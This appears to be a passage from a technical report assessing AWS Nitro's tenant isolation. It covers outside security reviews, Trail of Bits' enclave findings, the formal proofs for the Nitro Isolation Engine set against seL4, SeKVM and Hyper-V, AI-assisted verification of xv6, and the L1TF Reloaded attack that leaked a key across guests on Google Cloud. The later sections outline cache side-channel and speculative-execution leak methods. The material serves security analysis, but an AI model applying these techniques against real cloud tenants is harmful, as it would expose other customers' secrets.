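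Later descriptions of NCC Group's review are broader. Wilson writes on a 2026 slide that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", although AWS also claims that the hypervisor keeps tenants apart, which NCC Group did not assess. Saidi, announcing the Isolation Engine in June 2026, writes that third parties such as NCC Group "have independently validated our approach". This is defensible if "our approach" refers only to protection from operators, whom the previous sentence concerns. But the next paragraph is about isolating guests from each other as well as from operators, so a reader could easily assume that NCC Group had examined both.

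### Trail of Bits on Nitro Enclaves

Trail of Bits has published guides to enclave images and attestation (February 2024), the attack surface (September 2024) and the use of AWS's key service, KMS (August 2026). In the firm's threat model, the attacker controls the parent guest, including its kernel and the driver that communicates with the enclave. The firm assumes the hypervisor is sound, so the guides do not test its isolation. Most of the problems the firm found were in the parts that customers must assemble themselves.

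An enclave starts from a single file containing a Linux kernel, a boot command line and two or more ramdisks, which are archives of programs. The customer supplies the application, while AWS supplies a ready-made kernel, a startup program and a driver. Trail of Bits compared the copies of these AWS files on an EC2 guest with those in AWS's public repository and with its own build from the source code. AWS's two copies of the kernel matched, but the startup program and the driver differed in all three places. The firm did not report any tampering, and small build differences can change a program's hash. A customer would still have to analyse the files or trust AWS that they are safe.

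The measurements of the image have a weakness too. The hypervisor calculates them with a hash function, H, which gives a short fingerprint of its input. Leaving out an outer hashing step, the three that cover the enclave's code are:

PCR0 = H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ all ramdisks)

PCR1 = H(kernel ‖ command line ‖ first ramdisk)

PCR2 = H(remaining ramdisks)

The symbol ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end, with nothing to mark where one stops and the next begins. If the first ramdisk contained AB and the second CD, moving C into the first would leave PCR0 unchanged, because the joined text would still be ABCD. PCR1 and PCR2 would both change. Trail of Bits knew of no way to exploit this in 2024 but advises customers to check all three values.

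Trail of Bits came closest to testing the hypervisor when it examined the private code that reads enclave image files. It altered valid images and tried to start them. The hypervisor rejected files with a wrong checksum, but it accepted some damaged archives and checked only the first of several signatures. AWS's public inspection tool read some fields differently from the hypervisor, so the two could report different measurements for the same file. Trail of Bits therefore recommends building images from source, or starting an enclave and getting its measurements from the hypervisor.

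This code may also matter for tenant isolation, because customers can give the hypervisor their own images. If a malformed image from B could make the hypervisor write outside its buffers, B's owner might gain control of software that also protects A. Trail of Bits reported no such flaw, but it was studying how the format works, and trying a limited set of altered files without the source code could not rule one out.

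The September guide covers what an enclave has to get from outside. An attacker who could set an enclave's clock back might make it accept an expired security certificate. When Trail of Bits started an enclave without the hypervisor's clock, the enclave's date was 30 November 1999. The guide advises developers to check that an enclave is using the hypervisor's sources of time and random numbers.

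An enclave may also share the last-level cache with its parent, so a hostile parent might be able to infer secrets from the enclave's memory accesses. The firm's strongest remedy is to give the enclave an entire group of cores with its own last-level cache, which is expensive. The attestation also has to include this arrangement, or the enclave's users can't verify it. Writing cryptographic code so that its pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the secret is cheaper and helps in any case.

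When an enclave requests a key from KMS, it includes a signed attestation, and KMS encrypts the sensitive part of its response so that only the enclave can read it. But the attestation isn't tied to the rest of the request. According to Trail of Bits, someone who controls the parent could therefore attach the same attestation to a different request for up to five minutes. The attacker couldn't read the responses but could feed them to the enclave to confuse it. An attacker who can alter the traffic could also change which key a request names. The remedy is for the enclave to open its own encrypted connection to KMS and check it against a certificate built into the image. Trail of Bits also advises developers not to use AWS's C library for this task, because it found vulnerabilities there that a parent could use to attack the enclave.

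Some of the remaining risk lies with AWS. The encrypted connection probably ends before it reaches the tamper-resistant devices that hold the keys, so an AWS insider could theoretically interfere with the traffic. A customer can write a policy that nobody in its organization can change, but AWS's support staff can restore the default policy. A secret in an enclave can therefore depend on AWS staff even if nobody can log in to the host. This doesn't contradict NCC Group's findings, which concern Nitro hosts and not KMS.

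*SoK* (2025), an academic survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, assumes that customers need not trust the provider. It therefore excludes Nitro Enclaves, for which Amazon is both the provider and the hardware vendor. It assesses AWS's SEV-SNP guests instead, but finds that customers cannot verify the guest's operating system without trusting AWS, so AMD's signature gives them less independence from AWS than it might seem to. A second survey, *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), includes Nitro Enclaves. It notes that the role of Nitro's hardware in protecting them is unclear, and relies on AWS's claim that the hypervisor and memory controller enforce the isolation.

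### Reviews since 2023

No outside review of the Nitro Hypervisor, the Nitro Cards or the Isolation Engine appears to be public as of December 2026. Wilson lists four items under independent validation, but three are AWS's own whitepapers and service terms, and the fourth is the 2023 review. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2024) is a French translation of that review, released in March 2024 along with German and Italian translations.

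NCC Group has since done a similar review of Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service, which manages containerized programs and runs on top of Nitro. In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) assessed eight claims about whether AWS staff can access customers' content. They found that the service's design supports all eight, again relying on interviews and documents without hands-on testing. They considered only AWS personnel as attackers. One of the confirmed claims depends on a list of permitted commands, but neither the list nor the code that enforces it was in scope. They also assumed that Nitro protects data in memory, so the review adds no evidence about Nitro itself.

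Outside auditors have also examined the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026. It is a separate set of data centres for customers who want European control over their data. Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* relies on Nitro for its claim that nobody, including AWS employees, can access customer data running in EC2. AWS has since announced SOC 2 and C5 reports covering 69 services. These are Type 1 reports, so the auditors assessed the design and implementation of controls on one date, not how well the controls worked over time. The controls include staffing by EU residents, rules on where data may be stored, and separation from AWS's other regions. The reports may include some checks relevant to tenants, but AWS provides them only to customers, through their accounts.

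The Dutch government's supplier-management office, SLM Rijk, commissioned a separate investigation of the sovereign cloud from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. According to CIO Platform Nederland's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026), the firm found it unlikely, though not inconceivable, that the United States would gain access to data or that sanctions would interrupt the service. It concluded that any access would be limited to metadata and would not include customers' content. But the investigation was purely legal, so its conclusion about content did not test AWS's technical or organizational measures.

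For the Isolation Engine, Saidi says only that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

### What a review of tenant isolation would have to examine

Reviewers would have to start from B's position, with full control of a guest's operating system, and attack everything the guest can reach. That includes the hypervisor code that responds to privileged instructions, the emulated device that creates enclaves, the code that reads enclave images, and the virtual network and storage devices on the Nitro Cards. They would need the source code of the hypervisor and the card firmware to find errors that probing from outside would miss. They would also need a server where they could watch the effects of an attack, and AWS already has separate debugging hardware.

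Many errors would appear only when guests change, so reviewers would have to create, resize and destroy them repeatedly. After each change, they should check that no stage-two table or IOMMU entry still leads to memory that has been reassigned, and that the hypervisor has cleared that memory. They should also check that nothing useful remains in a core when one burstable guest replaces another. Reviewers could also try to make the control plane attach one guest's encrypted disk to another.

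Caches and other shared parts of the processor need separate experiments. Results for one processor may not apply to another, and EC2 uses chips from Intel, AMD and AWS itself. A useful report would say which chips the reviewers tested, how much data they could extract per second, and whether they tested small guests that share a cache or only large ones that don't.

Reviewers would also need to resolve NCC Group's uncertainty about whether the servers match the design. They could build the hypervisor from the source code they had read and compare it with the signed version on production servers. AWS replaces that version regularly, so they would need to review it again after major changes or at least examine the differences. The SKPP required evaluators to do much of this work for separation kernels, on far simpler hardware and for one fixed version.

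The published report should state how many people worked on the attacks and for how long, what they tried, and what they found, including flaws AWS has since fixed. Without those details, a customer can't tell whether the boundary withstood a year of expert effort or a week of routine tests. On Graviton5 servers, the Isolation Engine would make the hypervisor easier to review because the code that controls access to guests' memory and registers is small and separate, but the reviewers would still have to attack the Nitro Cards.

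## Machine-checked proof: the Nitro Isolation Engine, seL4 and other verified kernels

NCC Group could not vouch for Nitro's code, but a machine-checked proof can show how code behaves. Engineers describe a program and its intended behaviour mathematically, then write a proof that the two match. Software called a proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step is logically valid. AWS has now produced such a proof for part of the Nitro Isolation Engine.

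### The redesign on Graviton5

On servers with AWS's Arm-based Graviton5 processor, the Nitro Hypervisor still manages guests, but the Isolation Engine beneath it now enforces isolation. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the new component as a small Rust program whose main job is to control the stage-two tables. The hypervisor must call it to carry out any operation that touches a guest's memory or registers.

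Suppose B's owner uses a flaw in the hypervisor to take control of it. On a Graviton5 server, the hypervisor can't write to the stage-two tables, so the attacker can only send requests to the Isolation Engine. To reach A's keys, the attacker would need another flaw, either in the Isolation Engine or in something else that handles A's data, such as a Nitro Card. The attacker could still stop A from running, because the hypervisor does the scheduling.

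AWS turns the Isolation Engine on for every guest on a Graviton5 server. The first two instance families to use it, M9g and M9gd, became generally available in June 2026 in Virginia, Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026). AWS planned versions with more computing power or more memory for later in the year. Guests on Intel, AMD and older Graviton processors still depend on the original hypervisor.

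### One request through the check

Amazon Science published the formal specification of one case of a request named PSCI_CPU_ON. An Arm guest normally starts on a single virtual processor and uses this request to switch on the others. The published case is a mistake, in which a running virtual processor asks to switch itself on:

1. The virtual processor makes the request and names itself as the target.
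2. The Isolation Engine carries out several other checks, any of which could end the request with a different error.
3. It finds that the target is also the caller. A processor has to be on to make a request, so this one must be on already.
4. It returns the error code AlreadyOn and changes nothing else.

The specification of this trivial event is long, partly because it must state that everything else in the system stays unchanged. A tester would probably check the error code and a few related values. The proof rules out code that returns the right error but damages another guest's memory or tables, even if it does so only rarely.

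When the hypervisor asks to give B memory that A has just released, the Isolation Engine must clear that memory first. Amazon Science gives this clearing as an example of what the confidentiality and integrity theorems guarantee. AWS could not have completed the proof if some unusual order of verified operations let the code skip this step.

### Contracts for a restricted Rust

AWS wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that researchers in Cambridge and Munich originally developed. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains the choice as a compromise. Isabelle/HOL can express more than the simple logics that have powerful automatic solvers, and it leaves less of the work to people than the richest languages, which can express almost anything. Only a limited part of a proof assistant's code can normally create a theorem, so a mistake in the automation that AWS built on top should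 make a proof fail rather than let a false theorem pass.

Isabelle also needs a precise account of what each line of Rust does. AWS defined one for a subset of Rust that it calls μRust (micro Rust). μRust leaves out features such as traits, which let different types of data share an interface, and dynamic dispatch, which chooses a function while the program is running. These features are convenient for programmers but make it harder to reason about which code will run. AWS could avoid them because it designed the Isolation Engine for verification from the start.

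Each function has a contract, which consists of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. For a piece of code c, the usual notation is:

{P} c {Q}

Under AWS's version of this rule, if P holds when c starts, then c always finishes and Q holds afterwards. Many proofs of this kind show only that Q holds if the code finishes. AWS's stronger version, called total correctness, also rules out endless loops, crashes and memory errors, because any of these would prevent c from finishing in a state that satisfies Q.

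The contracts use separation logic, which was designed for programs that manipulate memory through pointers. Its main symbol, ∗, joins two descriptions that apply to separate parts of memory. This gives a useful rule:

if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ F} c {Q ∗ F}

Let P describe B's stage-two tables and F describe A's. If an engineer proves that c updates B's tables correctly and uses only the memory that P describes, the rule implies that A's tables stay unchanged. Without the rule, every proof about B would need a separate argument about every other guest on the server.

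To prove a contract, AWS's tools work out the weakest precondition, wp(c, Q), which is the least demanding condition that guarantees Q after c runs. The remaining task is to prove that the contract's precondition is at least as strong:

P ⇒ wp(c, Q)

Amazon Science's example adds two 64-bit numbers, x and y. The addition is safe only if x + y ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest value a 64-bit number can hold. If the contract's precondition limits both numbers to 100, the sum is at most 200 and the proof is immediate. If the precondition sets no limits, the proof fails, and the engineer has to add a check to the code or a condition to the contract. Such an overflow can be serious in isolation code, for example when a program adds a length to an address to decide whether a request stays inside a guest's memory.

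### Refinement to a simpler model

Contracts about pointers and table entries are a poor starting point for proving that no secret ever leaks. AWS therefore also wrote a high-level model, in which each hypercall is a single indivisible step, and connected it to the contracts through a technique known as refinement. Write c for a state of the detailed system, a for a state of the simple model, and R(c, a) if a correctly describes c. Refinement then has this general form:

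if R(c, a) and the system moves from c to c′, then the model can move from a to some a′ with R(c′, a′)

The detailed system can therefore do only what the model allows. If no step in the model gives B a page that A still owns, no verified step in the code does either.

Refinement alone does not guarantee secrecy. Suppose the model lets a hypercall return either 0 or 1. Code that leaked A's key one bit per call would still satisfy the model, because both values are allowed. The developers of seL4, the best-known verified kernel, therefore removed such free choices from their specification before proving anything about information flow.

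### Noninterference, with two registers

Rushby's conditions for complete isolation compared what a guest observes before and after a step. AWS's confidentiality theorem instead compares two possible states of the whole system. Write s ≈ t if a given observer cannot tell states s and t apart. Write D(s, e) for whatever the policy allows the system to disclose to that observer when event e happens in state s. The theorem has this general form:

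if s ≈ t and D(s, e) = D(t, e), and e takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′

If the observer cannot tell the two states apart before the step, and the permitted disclosures are the same in both, the observer still cannot tell them apart afterwards and so has learned nothing new about what was hidden.

Amazon Science illustrates the idea with two simple machines, each with a public register that the observer can read and a private one that it can't. Suppose machine s holds 0 in both registers, while machine t holds 0 in the public register and 1 in the private one. The public registers match, so s ≈ t. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. Afterwards, the public register is still 0 in s′ but is 1 in t′. The observer can tell them apart and deduce what was in each private register, although the program never copied the private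 value directly. This program breaks the rule if the policy permits no disclosures.

If the policy permitted the system to disclose the private register, D(s, e) would be 0 and D(t, e) would be 1. The rule applies only when the two are equal, so the same leaky program would pass. Some disclosures are unavoidable, because a hypervisor can't manage a guest without learning some of what the guest has asked for. But the strength of the theorem depends on which disclosures are permitted, and AWS's public summaries don't list them. The summaries do describe an "expansive" observer that monitors the system's actions, which is the right choice for a theorem about secrecy.

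AWS states integrity more simply. An operation on B must leave A's private state unchanged, which is close to Rushby's second equation.

Both properties apply to one step at a time. If every step preserves them, any sequence of steps does too, so AWS doesn't have to examine each possible order of events. The argument fails if the sequence includes an operation that the proof doesn't cover.

### Which operations the proof covers

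Mulligan's December 2025 announcement described about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and stated that the Isolation Engine behaves as specified "for all operations", such as virtual machine creation, memory mapping and abort handling. (An abort occurs when a guest tries to use memory in a way its tables don't permit.) *Nitro Isolation Engine*, a conference abstract by Chong and Dockins, uses the same phrase and figure.

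AWS's later descriptions are narrower. By June 2026 the proof had grown to 330,000 lines, and Saidi wrote that it covered the hypercalls for starting, running and shutting down a guest. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave the most exact account in an abstract for the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP). The proof covered the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guests' power-control requests, various utility hypercalls and a subset of abort handling. It did not yet cover PCI device management or virtual interrupt handling.

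The same abstract still contains the phrase "all operations" a few sentences earlier, so AWS presumably means all the operations it has specified and verified. Nothing in Mulligan's announcement suggested that narrower meaning. Coverage was probably smaller in December than in June, since AWS added 70,000 lines in between.

The missing parts matter for tenant isolation. Each guest reaches its disks and network through virtual PCI devices on the Nitro Cards. If the unverified code gave B a device that belonged to A, B might read A's traffic or disk even if the memory-mapping code had no faults. Virtual interrupts notify a guest of events such as the arrival of a packet. Guests use them constantly, so B's owner would have many chances to look for mistakes in how the Isolation Engine handles them.

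The unverified code is also in the component that controls the stage-two tables. Rust prevents most of the memory errors that would let a flaw in one part of a program overwrite data in another, and AWS tests the whole component and searches for errors with the Kani model checker. But for device management and interrupts, customers have the same kind of assurance AWS offered for the older hypervisor, though the program is smaller and the language is safer.

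The proof also does not cover anything outside the Isolation Engine, including the Nitro Cards and the control plane's assignment of disks to guests.

### Compilers, locks and hardware

AWS proved its theorems about μRust code inside Isabelle, but the server runs machine code produced by the Rust compiler. Saidi lists the compiler's correctness among the assumptions. A compiler bug could introduce a flaw absent from the verified source. AWS reduces the risk by generating runnable code from its specifications and using it to test whether the real system conforms to them. These tests can find a mismatch but can't prove that none exists.

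Graviton5 has 192 cores, and several may make requests at the same time. If two cores changed the same table at once, the code on each could meet its contract and the result could still be wrong. The Isolation Engine uses locks to prevent this. According to Mulligan, AWS verified the locks and similar mechanisms with two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also reports that Amazon used Verus for key components of the Isolation Engine. When several tools are used, someone has to ensure that the property proved in one is the property that proofs in the others rely on. Amazon Science has promised a separate account of how AWS reasons about concurrent code.

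AWS also assumes that the hardware is correct. The proof includes a specification of the Graviton5 architecture, and the theorems hold for a processor that matches that specification. AWS has an advantage over most kernel developers here, because it designed the processor and can consult its own engineers. But a processor can follow its architectural specification and still leak secrets through how long its operations take.

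### What the proofs leave out about time

None of the properties that AWS lists in its announcements and conference abstracts concerns timing, and Rushby's conditions also left it out. The machines in the two-register example have no clock. If a program ran longer whenever the private register held 1, but left the public register alone, the final states would still look identical and the program would satisfy the formula. But an observer who timed the program could tell whether the private register held 1.

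This gap matters on Graviton5. The processor has 192 MB of level 3 cache, and AWS's design documents say that smaller guests may share a last-level cache with other customers. B could fill part of that cache with its own data, wait, and then measure how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads would show that A had used the same part of the cache. B would make no forbidden memory access for the Isolation Engine to block.

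AWS has proved timing properties for smaller programs. For s2n-tls, its library for encrypted connections, AWS used formal methods to show that secrets have a negligible effect on how long the code runs. This protects the secrets that the library handles, but not other programs in A whose use of the cache depends on a secret.

The developers of seL4 acknowledge the same problem. In seminar slides, Heiser (2016), one of the project's leaders, described the kernel as provably free of storage channels, which pass information through memory and other stored state, and presented timing as the remaining problem. The seL4 group proposes time protection, in which the kernel divides the shared cache between compartments, clears each core's private caches when it switches between them, and makes every switch take the same time. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* lists a prize-winning paper on the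 concept in 2018, a three-year grant to verify it from 2019, and a workshop paper on verification in July 2026. Eight years of work by the leading group in the field have not produced a finished proof for the whole kernel, which suggests that AWS will not close this gap quickly either.

Part of the solution has to come from the hardware, because a kernel can't clear or divide a structure that the processor gives it no control over. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* defines isolation by comparing enclaves on one chip with unconnected machines, as Rushby did in 1981, but it counts individual clock cycles. The paper proves that a processor design meets this definition, which shows that timing isolation is provable if designers build the hardware for it. No large cloud provider has announced such a proof for a server processor.

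### Whether outsiders can check the work

The proof assistant Isabelle checked AWS's quarter-million-line proof in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to Amazon Science. If AWS released the files, anyone with some training could repeat the check and read the definitions. Reading the definitions is more important, because Isabelle guarantees that the theorem follows from them, but only people can judge whether the definitions of "observer" and "permitted disclosure" match what a customer needs.

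AWS has promised this access but does not appear to have provided it publicly as of December 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* (2026) reported that AWS, when it previewed Graviton5, said it would let customers review the implementation and proofs. In June 2026, Saidi still described access for third parties as a plan. Wilson lists a 2026 white paper on the Isolation Engine as "open for public review", but readers can't rerun the proofs in a proof assistant from a white paper.

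AWS has given outsiders some access by publishing AutoCorrode, the library that contains μRust, its separation logic and its proof automation. The project description on Ecosyste.ms includes a short tour in which the tools prove that simple functions satisfy their contracts. A three-hour tutorial at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, gave researchers in 2026 hands-on exercises with examples from the Isolation Engine. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, co-wrote the ITP abstract, and a team with that experience is unlikely to have misreported what Isabelle accepted. The remaining uncertainty is about the scope and meaning of the theorems, and releasing the files would largely settle it.

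### seL4

The seL4 microkernel is the obvious standard for comparison, and AWS acknowledges it as an inspiration. A microkernel provides only basic services, such as memory protection and communication, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. seL4 works as a separation kernel when it is configured with fixed compartments and no unwanted channels between them.

seL4's developers completed a proof of functional correctness in 2009, for about 8,700 lines of C. They later proved integrity and, in 2013, an information-flow property similar to AWS's confidentiality theorem. Another proof connects the C code to the compiled program on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors, so customers on those platforms don't have to trust the compiler, unlike customers on Graviton5. seL4's source and proofs are public, so anyone can inspect the definitions and run the checks. According to Amazon Science,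 the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code.

seL4's proofs apply only to certain configurations, and a cloud server would differ from them in several ways. The established proofs cover a kernel running on one core. The original information-flow proof also requires a fixed schedule and allows no device interrupts, so programs have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. Devices that use DMA have to be trusted or confined by hardware. The version for 64-bit Intel-compatible processors, which most cloud servers use, has a proof that its C code is functionally correct but no information-flow or binary proof. The proofs also assume that the startup code, some assembly code and cache management are correct.

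seL4's restrictions are reasonable for a device with a fixed job, but would be hard to accept on a server with 192 cores and changing customers. Its proof is deeper and more complete than AWS's, but it covers a simpler system that has to do less. For protection against a state attacker, seL4 has the advantage that its proofs are public and do not depend on trusting the compiler, but this helps only customers who can accept its restrictions.

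The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) includes two smaller projects on related problems: a verified separation kernel for an older Arm architecture and a proof of memory isolation for a virtualization model that includes caches. The caches make the model more realistic, but the proof does not cover the code of a working hypervisor.

### SeKVM and Hyper-V

Researchers at Columbia University anticipated much of AWS's design with SeKVM, a modified version of the KVM hypervisor. *Columbia Engineering Team Builds First Hacker-resistant Cloud Software System* (Evarts, 2021), a university announcement, describes how the team moved the parts of KVM that enforce security into a small core and left the rest of KVM and Linux outside it. They then proved that the core protects guests' data even if the rest fails. The core has about 4,000 lines of code, within the limit that Kleidermacher and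 Wolf reported for the most rigorous evaluations.

SeKVM's proofs are stronger in one respect than what AWS has publicly described. Arm processors can make one core's memory writes visible to other cores out of order, so a proof that assumes a simple order may not hold on the real machine. *Formalization of security* notes that the SeKVM proofs cover both the simple order and a "relaxed" model that allows this reordering. The survey also says the proofs are about a model of KVM, so here too one has to trust, to some extent, that the model matches the running code.

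From 2007 to 2010, Microsoft worked with German universities on a more ambitious project, Verisoft XT, to verify Hyper-V's existing code, about 100,000 lines of C and assembly. The researchers built VCC, a verifier for concurrent C, and used it on substantial parts of the hypervisor. They did not publish a finished proof that the whole hypervisor isolates its guests. Hyper-V was more than ten times the size of seL4, and its developers had not written it with verification in mind. AWS avoided this difficulty by leaving the Nitro Hypervisor unverified and moving the critical work into a new program.

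| System | Code in the verified part | Main result | Main assumptions and gaps | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Isolation Engine | AWS calls it small; its announcements give no line count | Correct behaviour, confidentiality and integrity for core operations | Compiler and hardware; device management and virtual interrupts not yet covered; no announced timing property | AWS's public cloud, on Graviton5 |
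| seL4 | About 8,700 lines of C in 2009 | Correct behaviour, integrity and information flow; binary proof on some processors | Hardware and startup code; one core; restricted configuration for information flow; no finished timing proof | Embedded and defence systems |
| SeKVM | Roughly 4,000 lines | Confidentiality and integrity of guests on a multicore machine | Hardware; side channels out of scope | Research prototype |
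| Hyper-V (Verisoft XT) | Parts of about 100,000 lines | Correct behaviour of the parts verified | No published isolation proof for the whole hypervisor | Product in wide use, without a complete proof |

### The claim to be first

Saidi of AWS calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but Amazon Science's announcement makes the narrower claim that it is the first one deployed in a commercial cloud.

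SeKVM makes the broader claim hard to defend. Evarts called it "the first formally verified system for cloud computing" five years earlier, and it was based on a hypervisor that cloud providers use. Mulligan's own announcement lists SeKVM among the landmark projects that inspired AWS's work. The narrower claim appears to be correct. Evarts wrote in 2021 that major cloud companies were exploring how to use SeKVM, but no provider seems to have announced using it in production. Microsoft did run a partly verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud, but without a published theorem about isolation.

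"Formally verified hypervisor" also needs qualification. AWS has not verified the whole Nitro Hypervisor, which is acceptable for secrecy because most of it can no longer access guests' data. The Isolation Engine is the part that has to be correct, and AWS hasn't finished verifying that either. More accurately, AWS runs the first commercial cloud hypervisor with a machine-checked isolation proof for its core operations, which is still a considerable achievement. InfoQ claims that the boundary offers a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud guest. This is plausible for attacks on the hypervisor's logic, but a confidential virtual machine with AMD's protection addresses the threat of a dishonest provider, which AWS's proof does not cover.

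### AI agents and the cost of proof

The developers of seL4 spent about 20 person-years on their original proof, including the time to build tools. Few companies would put that much work into verifying software they could test instead. In 2026 two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified an entire small operating system kernel in 102 days with the help of AI agents (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*).

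Their subject was xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It was not designed for verification, and its multicore support, interrupts, DMA and file system make verification harder. The researchers planned the overall structure of the proof and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help write the intermediate specifications and the proofs. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with fewer than 30 for seL4 in 2009. A proof of that size would be hard to write or maintain by hand, but people don't have to read it, because a proof assistant checks every step.

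The agents also made a more detailed proof practical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the compiled kernel, byte by byte, against an existing formal model of a RISC-V processor, so their theorem, unlike AWS's, doesn't depend on the compiler. It covers startup, page tables, interrupts, devices that write to memory, and sudden loss of power. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash the kernel, and one in the processor model. The bug in the model shows the risk of assuming that a hardware specification is right.

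The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the contribution of AI, because the xv6 researchers could use mature tools and a processor model that did not exist in 2009. The two proofs also establish different properties. The xv6 theorem implies that one process can't corrupt the kernel or another process, but it does not include noninterference, so a process might still learn another's secrets. It also doesn't guarantee that programs keep making progress. The theorem assumes that the processor reorders memory operations only in certain limited ways, so it doesn't cover processors that reorder them more freely. Noninterference is the most important missing property for a cloud host, and nobody has yet shown that agents can prove it as quickly.

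Even so, the result changes what a customer can reasonably ask of a provider. If two people can verify a whole kernel in a little over three months, adding device management and virtual interrupts to the Isolation Engine looks manageable, and so does a proof of the compiled program. Proofs that take less work would help most with maintenance, because AWS has to repair its proof whenever it changes the verified code, and a provider under pressure to release a patch might otherwise be tempted to ship it before repairing the proof. AWS has started to build tools for this. AutoCorrode includes an experimental plugin that lets AI agents explore and edit Isabelle proofs, either alone or with a person.

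## Attack experiments: what leaked from Google Cloud and from AWS

AWS's proof for the Isolation Engine assumes a correct processor and leaves out timing, so customers need other evidence about leaks through the hardware. The best available evidence comes from researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, who tested the same attack on servers rented from Google and AWS. They ran two guests on each and tried to read one guest's secrets from the other. They recovered a web server's private key on Google Cloud, but on AWS they read only some of the hypervisor's own data and none of the other guest's memory.

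The researchers call the project Rain and the attack L1TF Reloaded. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues notified Google and AWS in May 2025 (*Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, 2025). The team went public that August at WHY2025, a Dutch hacker conference, but stayed anonymous while their paper was under review (*Spectre in the real world*, 2025). Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues published the full results in *Rain* (2026).

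### The test on two clouds

The researchers used two guests of their own, A and B. Guest A ran Nginx, a common web server, with its default settings. It held the private key that proves the site's identity, so anyone with the key could impersonate the site. The researchers tried to steal the key using guest B, which they controlled as any customer would control a rented guest.

Google's server was an N1 and AWS's was a C5, the family with which AWS retired Dom0. Both had Intel Skylake processors, which are vulnerable to L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw that researchers reported to Intel in January 2018. The team rented dedicated hosts, so no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software as the dedicated ones, so the results should apply to shared servers too. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could get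 a guest placed on the same server as a chosen victim.

Google and AWS permitted the attacks and knew in advance which machines the researchers would target and when, but supplied no information about their hypervisors or defences. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*, AWS says it sponsored part of the research. Google provided its dedicated server for free. This support is a reason for some caution about the results, but they embarrassed one of the sponsors, and both companies reproduced the attack with the researchers' code. That code is public, so other specialists can examine the method in detail, which they cannot do for the NSA's attack tests on INTEGRITY-178B.

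### Two flaws that seemed harmless apart

On an affected Intel processor, L1TF lets a guest briefly read whatever is in the level 1 data cache of its core, regardless of the stage-two tables. Software can remove the flaw completely only by turning off stage-two translation, which would make the server far too slow. Providers instead try to keep other people's data out of that cache by clearing it at certain points before a guest runs and never letting two tenants use one core at the same time.

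These measures leave a gap because the hypervisor also runs on B's core whenever it handles a request from B. An Intel core normally has two hardware threads, and one of B's threads can keep running while the hypervisor works on the other. This seemed tolerable because the hypervisor usually loads only its own records about B. Linux's developers knew of the gap and called it "debatable" whether anyone could exploit it in practice.

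The second flaw is a partial form of Spectre. Processors guess what a program will do next and start doing it early. In some parts of the hypervisor's code, a wrong guess can make the processor load data that the program should never access. The processor discards the result, but the data stays in the cache for a moment. An ordinary Spectre attack also needs code that reveals the data. These parts of the hypervisor lack such code, so developers considered them fairly safe. L1TF removes the need for it by letting B read the data directly from the cache.

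Google had searched KVM for such code in 2020 and removed what it found, but Hertogh and colleagues found another case by reading the public source. The pattern is little more than a check on a number followed by a lookup in a list. It is so common that they doubt anyone can remove every instance.

### What came out

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs across six servers recovered the entire key. The average time was 14.2 hours, but an early search could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took about 25 minutes. Those servers were mostly idle, so the researchers repeated the test with extra guests that put heavy loads on the caches, disks and network, while an outside machine contacted the web server 100 times a second. All ten of these runs succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

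On AWS, the researchers read hypervisor memory at the same speed, about one byte a second, but more accurately. About 95% of the bytes were correct, compared with 50% on Google Cloud, where a defence that Google has not described interfered with the readings. They discovered that A existed and read some of the hypervisor's records about it, but could not read A's own memory.

Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of development and testing, although Google has had systems since 2018 to detect some L1TF attacks. The lack of reported thefts by this method is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

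| Barrier | Google Cloud | AWS | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants never use a core at the same time | Present | Present | Blocked direct leaks between guests, but not leaks through the hypervisor |
| Clearing the cache before a guest runs | Present, in some cases | Present, in some cases | Did not stop it |
| Google's undisclosed defence against L1TF | Present | Not applicable | Caused more errors, but the key still leaked |
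| Guest memory removed from the hypervisor's address space | Absent at the time | Present | Stopped B from reading A's memory |
| Monitoring | Present | Present | Did not detect it |

### Why A's memory stayed out of reach on AWS

A program can load only data for which it has an address. Standard Linux gives its kernel an address for every byte of physical memory, and Google's host did the same, so B could make the hypervisor load A's key. AWS had removed guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the hypervisor had no address for A's key and the same attack could not reach it. Tyche's designers argued for a similar separation.

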